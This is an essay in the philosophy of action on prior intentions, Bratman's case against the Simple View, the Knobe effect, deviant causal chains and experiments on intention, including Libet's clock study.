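The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can be writing a letter, in a broad sense, while cooking a snack. In that sense, the man is still digging his pond while he sleeps, and his intention that night would then be an intention in action. It can also be a prior intention, because it came before Sunday's digging but partway through digging the pond. An intention is prior only in relation to a particular action or part of one.

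By this reasoning, the last few steps of the man who crossed the street on impulse also came after an intention he had when he was halfway across. But he did not have to settle anything in advance to take them. The pond did require him to settle something in advance, because he had to order the liner before he could lay it.

Even a very long task may need no planning if it doesn't require this kind of preparation. Suppose a jigsaw puzzle lies on a table in the hall, and a woman adds a piece or two whenever she passes and feels like it. After a month she has completed it, though she may have formed the intention to finish it only on the last evening. Nobody could build a house like that, since builders have to order bricks before they lay them and lay the foundations before the walls.

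Some philosophers, including Thompson, think that any division between intending, preparing and doing is largely arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with an omelette. Checking the ingredients, buying milk, melting butter and breaking the eggs all look like phases of a single activity. Whether buying the milk is part of making the omelette may well be arbitrary. But someone who has only decided to make one can drop the idea without leaving anything half made, which is no longer possible once they have poured the eggs into the pan.

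### An intention formed a fraction of a second before

The definition of a prior intention leaves open how long before the action it must exist. This is a problem for anyone who thinks intentions cause movements. If causes come before their effects, even by a moment, then an intention precedes every intentional movement. If that were enough to make the intention prior, the wave would have a prior intention, as the phone call did.

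Searle can avoid this result because, on his theory, an action starts with the intention in action, not the movement. An intention that occurs half a second before the arm moves then does not precede the action. Laboratory timing of decisions can therefore show that an intention was prior only if we assume some view of when an action starts.

It seems better to look at what the person intends to do. A sprinter on the starting blocks intends to run when the gun goes. She may wait only two seconds, but in that time she has already decided what to do and is not yet doing it. If the starter calls the runners back, she will have had the intention without running. The man who waves back intends to wave now, so his intention is not prior, even if his arm takes a moment to start moving.

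Some cases will remain unclear, such as a swimmer who decides to jump into cold water and hesitates for an instant at the edge. A killer who had a few seconds to think may be equally hard to classify. The classification depends on whether he decided to kill before he began to act, and the number of seconds is only evidence of that.

In the table, "yes" under "intention in action" means that the person acts on purpose, whatever acting on purpose is. The table leaves out effects that people foresee but don't aim at, and things that have no intentions, such as the wind.

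| Kind of act | Needs a prior intention? | Needs an intention in action? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a resolution, carrying out one's own plan, premeditated killing | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| Acts that require advance preparation, coordination or a decision made ahead of time | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| Acts on impulse, such as waving back | No | Yes |
| Idle acts, such as doodling | No | Yes, unless the person is unaware of doing them |
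| Small acts inside a larger one, such as changing gear | No | Yes |
| Habits that serve a current aim, such as making the morning coffee | No | Probably; Carruthers disagrees |
| Slips of habit, such as brushing one's teeth by mistake | No | No |
| Skilled responses, such as a backhand return | No, though the player usually intends beforehand to return the serve | Probably; Carruthers disagrees |
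| Acts expressing emotion, such as kicking a door | No | Yes |
| The first turn away from a sudden danger | No | Probably not |
| Later stages of a long task begun on impulse | Only if they require preparation or a decision in advance | Yes |
| The movements of Frankfurt's spider | No | Disputed |
| Reflexes, tics and startle | No | No |

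## Doing something intentionally without intending it

Someone who waves back on the spur of the moment presumably intends to wave while waving. A natural generalisation is that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do that very thing. Bratman called this thesis the *Simple View* and became its best-known critic.

The Simple View requires an agent who does something intentionally to intend to do that thing at the time of acting. The intention need not be formed beforehand, so the man who waves satisfies the view as long as he intends to wave while he does so. Suppose a woman plans for months to run a marathon and wears out her shoes running it. Her prior intention was to run the race. If she wore out the shoes intentionally, the Simple View implies that she also intended to wear them out.

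Someone who is starting a car on purpose surely intends to do something, and starting the car is the obvious candidate. This supports the view that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. The view also gives a simple account of how intending is related to acting intentionally. Searle accepted it, and thought that philosophers who rejected it had confused prior intentions with intentions in action. Bratman replied that his objection does not depend on when the intention begins.

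### Two targets

In Bratman's example, a woman plays a video game in which she has to guide a missile into a target. She is good at such games, but this one is hard and she doubts she will succeed. If she hits the target in the way she was trying to, through her own skill, she hits it intentionally. In a second version, she is ambidextrous and plays two of these games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked and shut down if both targets are about to be hit. She knows this, but there is a reward for hitting either target, and she thinks the extra chance is worth the risk of a shutdown. She hits target 1.

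Bratman's argument runs as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. She was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2. So if she intended to hit target 1, she also intended to hit target 2.
4. She knew that she could not hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows one cannot both do.
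5. But there was nothing irrational about her strategy.
6. So she did not have both intentions, and by step 3 she had neither. The Simple View is false.

Step 4 depends on the requirement that rational intentions fit together, which Bratman also used against Davidson. Desires do not have to meet this requirement. For example, a man may reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he has time for only one.

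A quicker argument against the Simple View starts from the premise that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, a theory Davidson opposed. The player doubts that she will hit anything, so on this theory even the game with one target is a counterexample. Bratman did not rely on this argument because he also doubted the theory. A cyclist, for example, may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may well forget. Step 4 requires only that the player's intentions be compatible with her beliefs, not that she believe she will succeed.

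One could object to step 1 that the player intentionally hit *one of the targets*, not target 1 in particular, and she certainly intended to hit one of them. Bratman agrees that this description would be right if she had fired a single gun at two targets close together. But here each target separately guides one of her attempts, and she stops trying to hit target 1 because she sees that she has hit it. This seems a good answer, and it leaves step 4 as the weakest point in the argument.

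### Is it irrational to intend both?

Hugh McCann and Frederick Adams both defend the Simple View. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out the main arguments that the player can rationally intend to hit each target. One is that she is trying to hit each target, and trying to do something involves intending to do it. Another is that each hit is a goal she has settled on pursuing, and to intend something just is to have it as a settled goal. If she can rationally try for both and have both goals, she must also be able to rationally intend both.

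Bratman answers that the player needs only to intend to *try* to hit each target, or perhaps to hit each one if she can. But this answer assumes that someone can try to hit a target without intending to hit it, which his opponents deny.

Bratman also has to explain what directs her hands, since an intention to try does not seem to be aimed at anything beyond the trying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later answer was that she has a *guiding desire* to hit target 1. A guiding desire controls what a person does in pursuit of a goal, but it does not have to meet the demand for consistency that applies to intentions. Asked with what intention she is moving her left hand, she will naturally say "to hit target 1", so Bratman has to treat "with the intention of" as ambiguous and say that here it describes a guiding desire.

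McCann objected that this adds states that closely resemble intentions, and that it breaks the connection between intending and acting with an intention, which a theory of intention ought to explain. One can instead say that a guiding desire *is* an intention. The player then intends to hit each target, and the demand for consistency becomes a general rule that a good enough reason, such as the reward, can outweigh.

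Núñez suggests a more exact rule, that it is irrational to intend two things if you believe that *intending* one would prevent the other. The player believes that hitting target 1 would prevent her from hitting target 2, but she doesn't believe that intending to hit target 1 would, since she may well miss. If target 1 were so easy that she was sure to hit it, deciding to hit it would mean giving up on target 2, and intending to hit both would be irrational. Núñez argues only that people who think the player can rationally have both intentions can still accept this rule, not that the rule is correct.

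Rational intentions seem to conflict in other cases too. An author may believe every statement in her book and also believe, as she admits in the preface, that the book contains a mistake. Goldstein (2016), in *A preface paradox for intention*, constructs a parallel case in which someone rationally intends to do each of twenty things and also intends to leave at least one undone.

Richard Holton's solution is that people can have *partial intentions*, just as they can have partial beliefs. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that someone with a partial belief takes both success and failure to be live possibilities. For Holton, the player has a partial intention to hit each target, and partial intentions need not fit together as full ones must. This rescues the Simple View only if a partial intention is enough to satisfy it.

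The video-game argument is persuasive if intentions are essentially parts of plans, because the player cannot plan on hitting both targets. But she could hardly plan on hitting the target in the single game either, because she strongly doubted that she would. Bratman was still willing to allow that she intended to hit it. Someone who thinks of an intention mainly as the state that guides a movement has little reason to accept step 4.

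### Known side effects

The player at least wanted to hit target 1. People also bring about effects that they foresee but do not want, and some philosophers think they do so intentionally. Adams and Mele discuss Gilbert Harman's example of a sniper who fires at the enemy knowing that the shot will alert them to his presence. Harman held that the sniper alerts them intentionally, although he does not intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws the same conclusion about a variant of Anscombe's man at the pump. This man is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He does not want to harm anyone, but according to the encyclopedia he poisons the inhabitants intentionally.

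It is fairly clear that these men do not *intend* the side effects. Bratman points out that a runner who intends to be at the track by nine will work out how to get there, but will not look for ways to wear out her shoes or check that they are wearing out. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, similarly note that a patient who goes to have a tooth filled may expect pain without intending it.

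It is less clear that the side effects are intentional. Bratman thought that a runner might wear out her shoes intentionally, especially if they were a family heirloom and she noticed them wearing out as she ran. He explained this by arguing that we use the word "intentional" partly to pick out what people are responsible for, and people cannot escape responsibility for a bad result by saying they did not want it.

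A defender of the Simple View can accept that the man at the pump is responsible for the deaths but deny that he caused them intentionally. We also hold careless drivers responsible for their accidents, even though they don't cause them intentionally. The man at the pump is much worse than a careless driver, but we can express this by saying he poisoned the household *knowingly*.

### The chairman and the environment

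Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested what people ordinarily say about such cases. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story, chosen at random. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The second version replaces "harm" with "help".

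Most of those who read about the harm (82 per cent) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference in a second experiment, in which 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally. When his order took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he did so intentionally.

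Participants also rated how much blame or praise the chairman or the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference in blame and praise might explain the difference in what people call intentional. The correlation alone does not show this, since people may have blamed the chairman more *because* they thought he had acted intentionally.

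Researchers have found the same pattern many times, including with other stories, in other cultures and among people of different ages (*The Knobe Effect*). They disagree about how to explain it. Knobe thinks moral judgements help determine whether people regard a side effect as intentional. He later suggested that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect from a decent person, who would be reluctant to harm the environment and would want to help it. The chairman's indifference therefore looks like willingness when the programme harms the environment, but falls short of the expected attitude when the programme helps.

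Adams and Annie Steadman proposed a different explanation. As Knobe notes in his reply to them, they did not dispute that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally", but they doubted that this use reveals the concept of intentional action. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, and people may call the harm intentional in order to blame him, whatever they think about his state of mind.

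Even if Knobe is right about the concept, his experiments do not refute the Simple View. He asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but not whether the chairman *intended* to harm it. If participants would have answered yes to both questions, they were applying the Simple View. The results are still a problem for anyone who defends the view by appealing to common sense, because the chairman seems to intend the same thing in both stories, which is to make money.

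### A weaker claim

Parts of skilled actions raise another problem for the Simple View. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to take a jump shot and knows he must stop on his left foot to do it. His plan need not include this detail, so he may not intend to stop on that foot. But if he has recently injured it and is aware of landing on it, he seems to stop on it intentionally. Ezio Di Nucci offered routine acts, such as changing gear, as further counterexamples. McCann (2011) replied in *The Simple View again* that it is not at all obvious that these acts violate the Simple View. A driver who changes gear without planning to may still intend to change gear as she does it.

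Whatever we decide about these cases, each involves some intention. The sniper intends to shoot, the chairman intends to start the programme, the basketball player intends to take his shot, and the woman with the two games intends at least to try to hit each target. This suggests the weaker claim that whatever a person does intentionally either carries out an intention or is part or a result of something that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends much the same claim. Adams and Mele similarly note that even if the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally without intending to, he does so as a result of an intention to fire.

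The claim states a necessary but not sufficient condition for acting intentionally. Davidson's man alerts the prowler as a result of carrying out his intention to turn on the light, but he does not alert him intentionally. The condition also does not require a prior intention, since a sniper who fires on impulse meets it too.

Spontaneous action might still be a counterexample. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you reach up and catch it, you do so intentionally, unlike when you blink as it comes towards you. But Bratman was unsure whether the catch involves an intention at all. He considered whether people have a standing intention to protect themselves from flying objects. That might explain catching a ball that comes straight at your face, but it would not explain catching one that a friend tosses gently to your side.

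If an intention has to be part of a plan, the catch probably does not involve one, and the weaker claim is false. On Adams and Mele's account, an intention can arise on the spot and set the goal that feedback guides the hand towards, so the catch can involve one even though you had no time to plan. This seems the better account of the catch. But if we count whatever guides a purposeful movement as an intention, the weaker claim means little more than that people guide what they do on purpose.

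## What it takes for an intention to cause an action

A sailor lets go of a rope on purpose. Most philosophers since Davidson would say that his intention to open his hand caused it to open. One way to test this claim is to ask whether the hand would have stayed shut without the intention, but this test can mislead. If a cramp would have forced the hand open at the same moment anyway, it would have opened even without the intention, although the sailor did let go on purpose.

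In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson considers cases of this kind, which Frankfurt had made well known. Davidson answers that whether the sailor lets go *intentionally* still depends on his attitudes. That is right, but as Davidson says himself, it is a logical truth. It already uses the notion of acting intentionally, so it can't explain what an intention does when it causes an action.

### Causes that last as long as their effects

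We usually think causes come before their effects. The man who waves back has an intention in action, which exists while he waves, but no prior intention. If a cause has to come first, his intention seems to come too late to cause the wave.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that an intention can be a simultaneous, sustaining cause of an action. The man's intention might keep his arm waving without having to start before the waving does.

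This explains why the arm keeps moving better than why it started. A causal theorist can say that the intention began an instant before the arm moved, which does not make it a prior intention, or that a desire and a belief started the movement, as the early Davidson held. Even during the action, causes can come before their effects. A woman crossing the street intends at one moment to lengthen her stride, and her stride lengthens at the next. Her intention to cross lasts as long as the crossing, but its earlier stages affect later stages of her walking. The timing objection therefore counts against the view that every intention is a cause that ends before the movement begins, but it doesn't show that intentions are not causes.

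Frankfurt complained that causal theories neglect what happens during an action. Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, notes that Frankfurt also blamed this neglect for a harder problem: an intention can cause exactly the intended result in the wrong way.

### The climber and the nephew

Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. He has a reason to let go, and the reason causes his hands to open, but he does not let go intentionally and may never even have chosen to.

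The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also describes a case from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A nephew intends to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. As he drives to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew's intention caused him to kill his uncle, since he would not otherwise have been on the road, but he did not kill him intentionally.

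Philosophers call both of these cases *deviant causal chains*, but the deviation occurs at a different point in each. A *basic action* is something a person can do without doing anything else in order to do it, such as raising a hand. Giving a signal by raising a hand is not basic. The nephew performed many basic actions, such as turning the wheel, and his intentions produced them in the ordinary way. The coincidence occurred later, between his driving and the death. The climber performed no action at all, because nervousness intervened between his wish and the movement of his hands.

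Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, explains why the climber's kind of case is harder to deal with. Suppose a gunman fires at an enemy and misses, but the noise gives the enemy a fatal heart attack. The gunman had a bullet in mind, not a noise, so we can see that what happened doesn't match his intention. But an intention to move one's hand doesn't specify what should happen in the nerves and muscles beforehand, so there is nothing to compare with what happened. Pears's own example is a resentful servant who wants to break the expensive vase he is carrying. The wish makes him nervous, he drops the vase, and it breaks on the tiles just as he wanted.

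Pears considers whether people have a general intention about these hidden causes. Someone who puts a coin in a vending machine intends to set off whatever mechanism delivers the matches, without knowing what it is. Perhaps the servant, in the same way, intends to set off whatever will make his hand open. But nervousness is one of the things that will make it open, so this intention would not rule out the way it actually opened.

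It is also not always clear where the movement ends and its results begin. Pears describes an experienced typist who types the letter S without knowing which finger he is using. Typing the S seems to be his basic action, although it involves a typewriter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that there are any basic actions. They would have to distinguish the two cases in another way.

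### Why Davidson gave up

The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that the result has to come about roughly as the agent expected in his practical reasoning. Davidson tested this on an example of Daniel Bennett's. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man had reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire a bullet that would hit and kill his victim. His reasoning did not include a stampede, so Armstrong can deny that he killed the victim intentionally. Armstrong can say the same about the nephew, who presumably did not plan to kill his uncle by running over a stranger.

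Davidson was unsure whether this completely solved the problem of results, but he thought the difficulty raised by the climber's case was insurmountable. If the climber reasoned at all, he reasoned that loosening his hold would rid him of the weight, and it did. The problem is how his reasons led him to loosen it. We might require his belief and his want to produce a further want, to loosen his hold now. But nervousness could have produced the further want, or that want could have made him so nervous that his hold loosened. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

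He also thought a full account would give us more than we could reasonably expect, because a list of the conditions under which attitudes always lead to an intentional action would give us a law for predicting what people do. But people can want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and fail to connect the two. He called our reliance on the word "cause" in these explanations "a cloak for ignorance" of detailed laws.

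Davidson's climber example shows only that being caused by suitable attitudes is not enough to make an action intentional. He still held that reasons are causes.

### Writing the cause into the intention

Searle's theory is about intentions, and Pacherie notes that Davidson's climber arguably has only a belief and a desire, not an intention. So suppose the climber has decided to let go in a minute, and the decision unnerves him and his hands open at once.

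On Searle's theory, an intention represents its own causal role, so the climber intends to let go as a result of this very intention. That condition alone doesn't exclude his case, because his hands did open as a result of it. The distinction between the two kinds of intention does exclude it, because the climber carries out his prior intention only if it produces an intention in action, which then produces the movement. Nervousness opened his hands before he had any intention in action. The theory also correctly implies that the nephew did not carry out his intention to kill his uncle. When he hit the pedestrian, his intention in action was to drive to the house, and he still meant to kill his uncle later.

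Pacherie calls this only a partial answer, because Searle still has to say how the two intentions must be connected. Nerves can also interfere one step later. Suppose the climber starts trying to let go, and the trying so horrifies him that his hands go limp. His hands have then opened as a result of an intention in action, as the formula requires. Similarly, the gunman in the story of the pigs had an intention in action to kill this man, and the man died as a result. Both cases go wrong in how the intention causes the result, which the phrase "as a result of this intention" doesn't specify.

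### Proximate guidance

Myles Brand and Alfred Mele give more specific accounts, on which an intention to act now has to set off the movement directly and then guide it. The climber's case meets neither condition. His nervousness came between the intention and the movement, and nothing guided his hands as they opened, so if the rope had caught on his glove, he would not have shaken it free.

The explanation of how an intention causes an action depends mostly on guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "directly" can't mean that nothing comes between the intention and the movement, since nerve signals always do. The requirement rules out only the wrong kind of intermediary. The appeal to guidance isn't circular, because guidance also occurs in things that don't act intentionally, such as thermostats.

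The nephew, however, was guiding his car, though not its collision with his uncle. Causal theorists therefore usually add a separate condition for results, much like Armstrong's, that things must go more or less as the agent planned. It is hard to say how closely the events must match the plan. A gunman who aims at the heart and hits the neck has still killed intentionally, and so has a poisoner who is wrong about how the poison works, but the man whose victim was trampled to death by a herd of pigs has not. There may be no exact boundary, but that doesn't seem a serious objection, since our ordinary judgements about such cases are not exact either.

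Quick, unplanned actions are harder for this account to explain. Levy considers someone who grabs a ball that suddenly flies across his field of vision. If this person saw that reaching out would fail, he would probably not look for another way to stop the ball, and the first hitch might end the attempt. Something adjusts his hand on the way to the ball, but it does so below the level of awareness at which Levy thinks intentions operate. Levy adds that Bratman's idea of a standing intention to protect oneself can't explain the first time someone catches something.

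A defender of guidance can reply that a person may have a goal and still give up on it easily. The man does stretch further if the ball is further away. But if only a motor representation guides his hand, guidance separates what he did from a reflex without showing that an *intention* caused it. Di Nucci goes further and argues, against Mele, that an agent can control an action without any psychological state causing it.

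### Movements that vary with the intention

In 1979 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed another repair, which requires the details of the movement to depend on the details of the intention. If I raise my arm slowly because I intend to, I would have raised it faster had I intended that. The climber's loosened grip fails this test, because fear would have loosened it in the same way even if he had meant to let the rope out an inch at a time or to open only his left hand.

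The requirement also handles the nephew's case if we extend it to results. If he had been driving along the same road to kill his aunt, he would have killed the same pedestrian. Although the car's movements depended on his intentions, whom he killed did not depend on whom he intended to kill. Similarly, the pigs would have trampled the same man if the gunman had been aiming at someone else nearby. Unlike the other repairs, this one therefore handles both kinds of deviance with a single idea.

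The first of its two weaknesses is that nervousness can also be sensitive to what a person intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. If he had intended to shake harder, he might have been more nervous and shaken harder. We can reply that nervousness would not have made him shake three times, pause and shake again if he had intended to do that. But then we need to say how many such changes in the intention the movement must be able to match.

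Peacocke himself raised the other difficulty. In his example, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intention from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce exactly the movement he intends. The movement varies perfectly with the intention, but it is doubtful whether the man is moving his arm. Peacocke excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions. This exclusion looks rather ad hoc, because an electronic device that did the same job for a paralysed patient would seem to give her back the use of her arm.

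Requiring instead that the route be reliable would exclude the nephew's case, but not every case in which someone fails to act on purpose. A route is reliable if it usually leads this person to success in circumstances like these. Very few people who set out for a relative's house to kill him run him over on the way, so the nephew's route is not reliable. But a timid climber whose hands go limp whenever he thinks of letting go has a very reliable route, and he still doesn't let go on purpose. To exclude him, we have to add that he could have let go in other ways if he had intended to, which brings back the requirement of variation.

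### Success that is no accident

These repairs all try to rule out some kind of luck. When people act intentionally, it is no accident that they are doing what they intend to do. Horst (2015) argues in *Actions and accidents* that the causal theory fails, for systematic reasons, to explain this. If that is right, adding another clause to the theory will not solve the problem.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the example of an archer who shoots well. A gust of wind blows her arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back, so that it hits the target. She guided the shot, the arrow flew from the bow to the target as she planned, and if she had aimed elsewhere it would have landed elsewhere. But the arrow hit the target by accident, and she arguably did not hit it intentionally. We could add a condition about wind, but somebody could then invent another accident. If we begin with an intention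 and a result that merely happen to match, and add a cause to connect them, it may always be possible for them to match by luck.

Horst proposes instead that an intention is an unusual sort of cause, one that could not be the cause it is without representing its effect. The fit between intention and action then needs no separate explanation. This resembles Anscombe's description of practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands, although she did not mean an efficient cause. Horst has to account for the person who intends to build a squirrel house but never buys the wood. That intention represents a squirrel house but does not produce one, so the connection between an intention and its effect must be one that circumstances can prevent.

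Intentional action may also tolerate some luck. In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien proposes that people regard an act as intentional when the agent's desire for an outcome is a strong cause of that outcome. If the outcome is left to chance, people judge that the desire was only a weak cause and are less willing to call the act intentional. On this view, accident is a matter of degree, and luck can be explained causally without a special kind of cause. The proposal fits the case of the nephew, whose wish to see his uncle dead contributed little to the collision, but it fits the timid climber less well, because his wish is a strong cause of his letting go.

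### Anscombe and Wilson: doing without the cause

In "The Causation of Action" (1983), Anscombe argued that carrying out an intention is not a causal relation between the act and the intention. She accepted that actions have causes, such as the signals a physiologist can trace when an arm moves. But she held that the intention is not another of these causes, because it need not be a distinct psychological state that exists before or alongside the action. If she is right, it is a mistake to look for the correct causal route from the climber's intention to his hands, because nothing he did carried out an intention.

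The person with the squirrel house is a problem for this view too. Anscombe can say that when someone is acting, the intention lies in how they understand the action. But someone who has an intention and has done nothing about it has no action to understand, so the intention may seem to be only a state of mind.

George Wilson (1989) also rejected the causal account, and took it as basic that people do one thing *in order to* do another. On his view, a person who acts intentionally intends what she is doing to promote or amount to a certain end. The climber did not let go intentionally, regardless of how his nervousness affected his hands, because they were not opening in order to get rid of the weight.

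Mele objected that such an intention might have no influence on the movement, in which case the movement would not be intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this misunderstands Wilson, who meant that doing something in order to achieve an end is a fact of its own kind, not that a mental state has to accompany the movement. But as Barry (2009) explains, causal theorists also accept that we explain actions by their goals, and claim only that these explanations are causal too. Wilson must therefore answer Davidson's question about what makes it true that someone acted for one of two motives and not the other. He must also explain why anyone who acts in order to achieve something wants to achieve it and believes that the action will help. This is easy if intention is a kind of desire that combines with beliefs, but much harder if acting for an end is basic.

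Wilson denied that there are intentions nobody has acted on. He held that someone who intends to do something later is already doing something with that intention, even if only watching for an opportunity or biding their time. This may be true of a burglar waiting for the lights to go out, but it is strained for the person with the squirrel house, who may not think about it for weeks. If someone can bide their time by doing other things, then the intention Wilson wanted to explain seems to be what makes those things count as biding their time.

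### Action before intention

Other philosophers keep mental states but reverse the order of explanation. In her 2007 book, Lucy O'Brien treats intentional action as basic, meaning that we cannot break it down into a mental state, a movement and a causal link. Levy and Holton have defended similar views. They follow a movement in the theory of knowledge. Philosophers long tried to define knowledge as true belief with good grounds, until they noticed that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock can have such a belief without knowing the time. After decades of failed attempts to repair the definition, Timothy Williamson proposed that knowledge is basic and that we should explain belief in terms of it. Levy sees the same pattern in the repairs to the causal theory.

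Past failure doesn't prove the point, but Holton offered a more direct argument. If intentional action consisted of a mental part and an environmental part, we could combine the mental part of one intentional action with the environmental part of another and get a third. But sometimes we can't. Suppose a woman rings a bell by pulling the left-hand rope, and on another day, when the ropes have changed places, she rings it by pulling the right-hand one. If we combine her intention on the first day with the position of the ropes on the second, the bell doesn't ring. The argument shows that the two parts are not enough for intentional action. It is a weaker objection to causal theories, because their proponents have always said that the parts must also be suitably related.

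Philosophers who treat intentional action as basic can still say something about it, and O'Brien claims to give an informative account that isn't a reduction. Still, a causal theorist can at least point to missing guidance in the climber's case, while a philosopher who says only that the climber was not acting intentionally hasn't explained why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of combining the two views by keeping intention as a mental state and treating the relation of *carrying out* an intention as basic. Deviant chains would then be no objection to explaining intentional action through intention, though they would still defeat the more ambitious attempt to explain it through events that are not themselves actions.

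Levy's own account is *disjunctive*, meaning it offers two alternatives with nothing underlying both. Some philosophers hold that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are different in kind and share no inner experience. Levy makes a similar claim about acting with the intention of opening a window. The person is either opening the window intentionally or engaged in some kind of failed opening, such as pushing at a frame that is painted shut. On this account, the two cases share no state of intending that causes the movement, so there is no need to ask how such a state causes it.

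This works well for the person pushing at the frame, who is at least doing something that has gone wrong. It is harder to extend to intentions for the future, which Levy also wants to explain through intentional action. Someone who plans to open the window tonight has not failed at anything. The plan can also last for hours without changing, whereas opening a window is a process with a beginning and an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how a state could be a form, even a defective one, of a process. A causal theorist can simply say that the person with the plan already has the state that will move their hand tonight if nothing interferes, but still has to say what counts as interference.

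## Experiments on whether intentions cause behaviour

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people who have vaguely been meaning to do something, such as phone a friend, are more likely to do it once they decide when. They find that these intentions do make a difference. Neuroscientists have mostly asked whether a conscious intention to act now comes early enough to start the movement, and their best-known experiment is often taken to show that conscious intentions come too late to matter. These findings don't conflict, because the psychologists studied distal intentions, which are intentions to act later, and the neuroscientists studied proximal ones, which are intentions to act now.

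### Changing what people intend

People who intend to exercise do more of it than people who don't, but enjoying exercise could produce both the intention and the behaviour. A better test of whether intentions cause behaviour is to change people's intentions and see what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 such tests. In each one, researchers randomly assigned participants to a treatment or a control condition, the treatment significantly strengthened the relevant intention, and the researchers compared what the two groups then did.

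Webb and Sheeran measured both changes by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of the control group on intention and about 64 per cent on behaviour. Strengthening an intention therefore seems to change behaviour, but by less than it changes the intention. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* reports that statistical simulations also suggest changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee a change in what they do.

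Random assignment shows that the treatments changed behaviour, but not that they did so by strengthening intentions. A leaflet that persuades people to swim may also tell them when the pool is open, which could get them swimming even if their intentions stayed the same. Intentions are a good candidate for the cause, since every treatment in the analysis strengthened them, but the figure of 0.36 may include other influences.

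### If-then plans

Gollwitzer's implementation intentions are if-then plans for carrying out an intention that someone already has. The dieter's plan to skip dessert, for example, serves an existing intention to lose weight. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that once someone has made such a plan, the situation controls the start of the action.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), a meta-analysis of 94 tests with over 8,000 participants, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that implementation intentions helped people reach their goals, with an average effect size of 0.65. In *The when and how of planning* (2025), Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests and found average effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal and rehearsed the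 plan.

According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 across all 642 tests and 0.27 for behaviour alone. Meta-analyses can overstate an effect if successful experiments are more likely to be published. One method of correcting for bias left the overall average almost unchanged, at 0.35, but another reduced it to 0.15. At 0.15, the average person with a plan would do better than about 56 per cent of people without one. So if-then plans probably help, but perhaps only a little.

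These experiments test whether a plan helps people achieve a goal they already have. Most compare a general prior intention with a more specific one, rather than comparing people who have an intention with people who have none. They are good evidence that a distal intention can affect what someone does later, and that its effect depends on whether it specifies the occasion for acting.

The experiments provide less evidence about what happens when the occasion arrives. When a dieter who planned to skip dessert opens the menu, he may form a proximal intention to skip it, or the menu may prompt him to refuse without one, much as a familiar kitchen sets off a habit. Either could explain why people with a plan are more likely to skip dessert.

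### Libet's clock

The American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet studied the last second or so before a movement. Earlier researchers had discovered the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that can begin a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared when this potential begins with when people first become aware of wanting to move.

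Their results come from five students, who sat in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light circle a small screen every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had made one full turn, the students flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers told them "to let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes recorded the activity of the forearm muscle and the voltage at the scalp. The readiness potential is hard to see in a single recording, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

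| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series where students sometimes planned ahead | about 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series where every movement was spontaneous | about 550 milliseconds |
| Student reports first wanting to move | about 200 milliseconds |
| Student reports actually moving | about 85 milliseconds |

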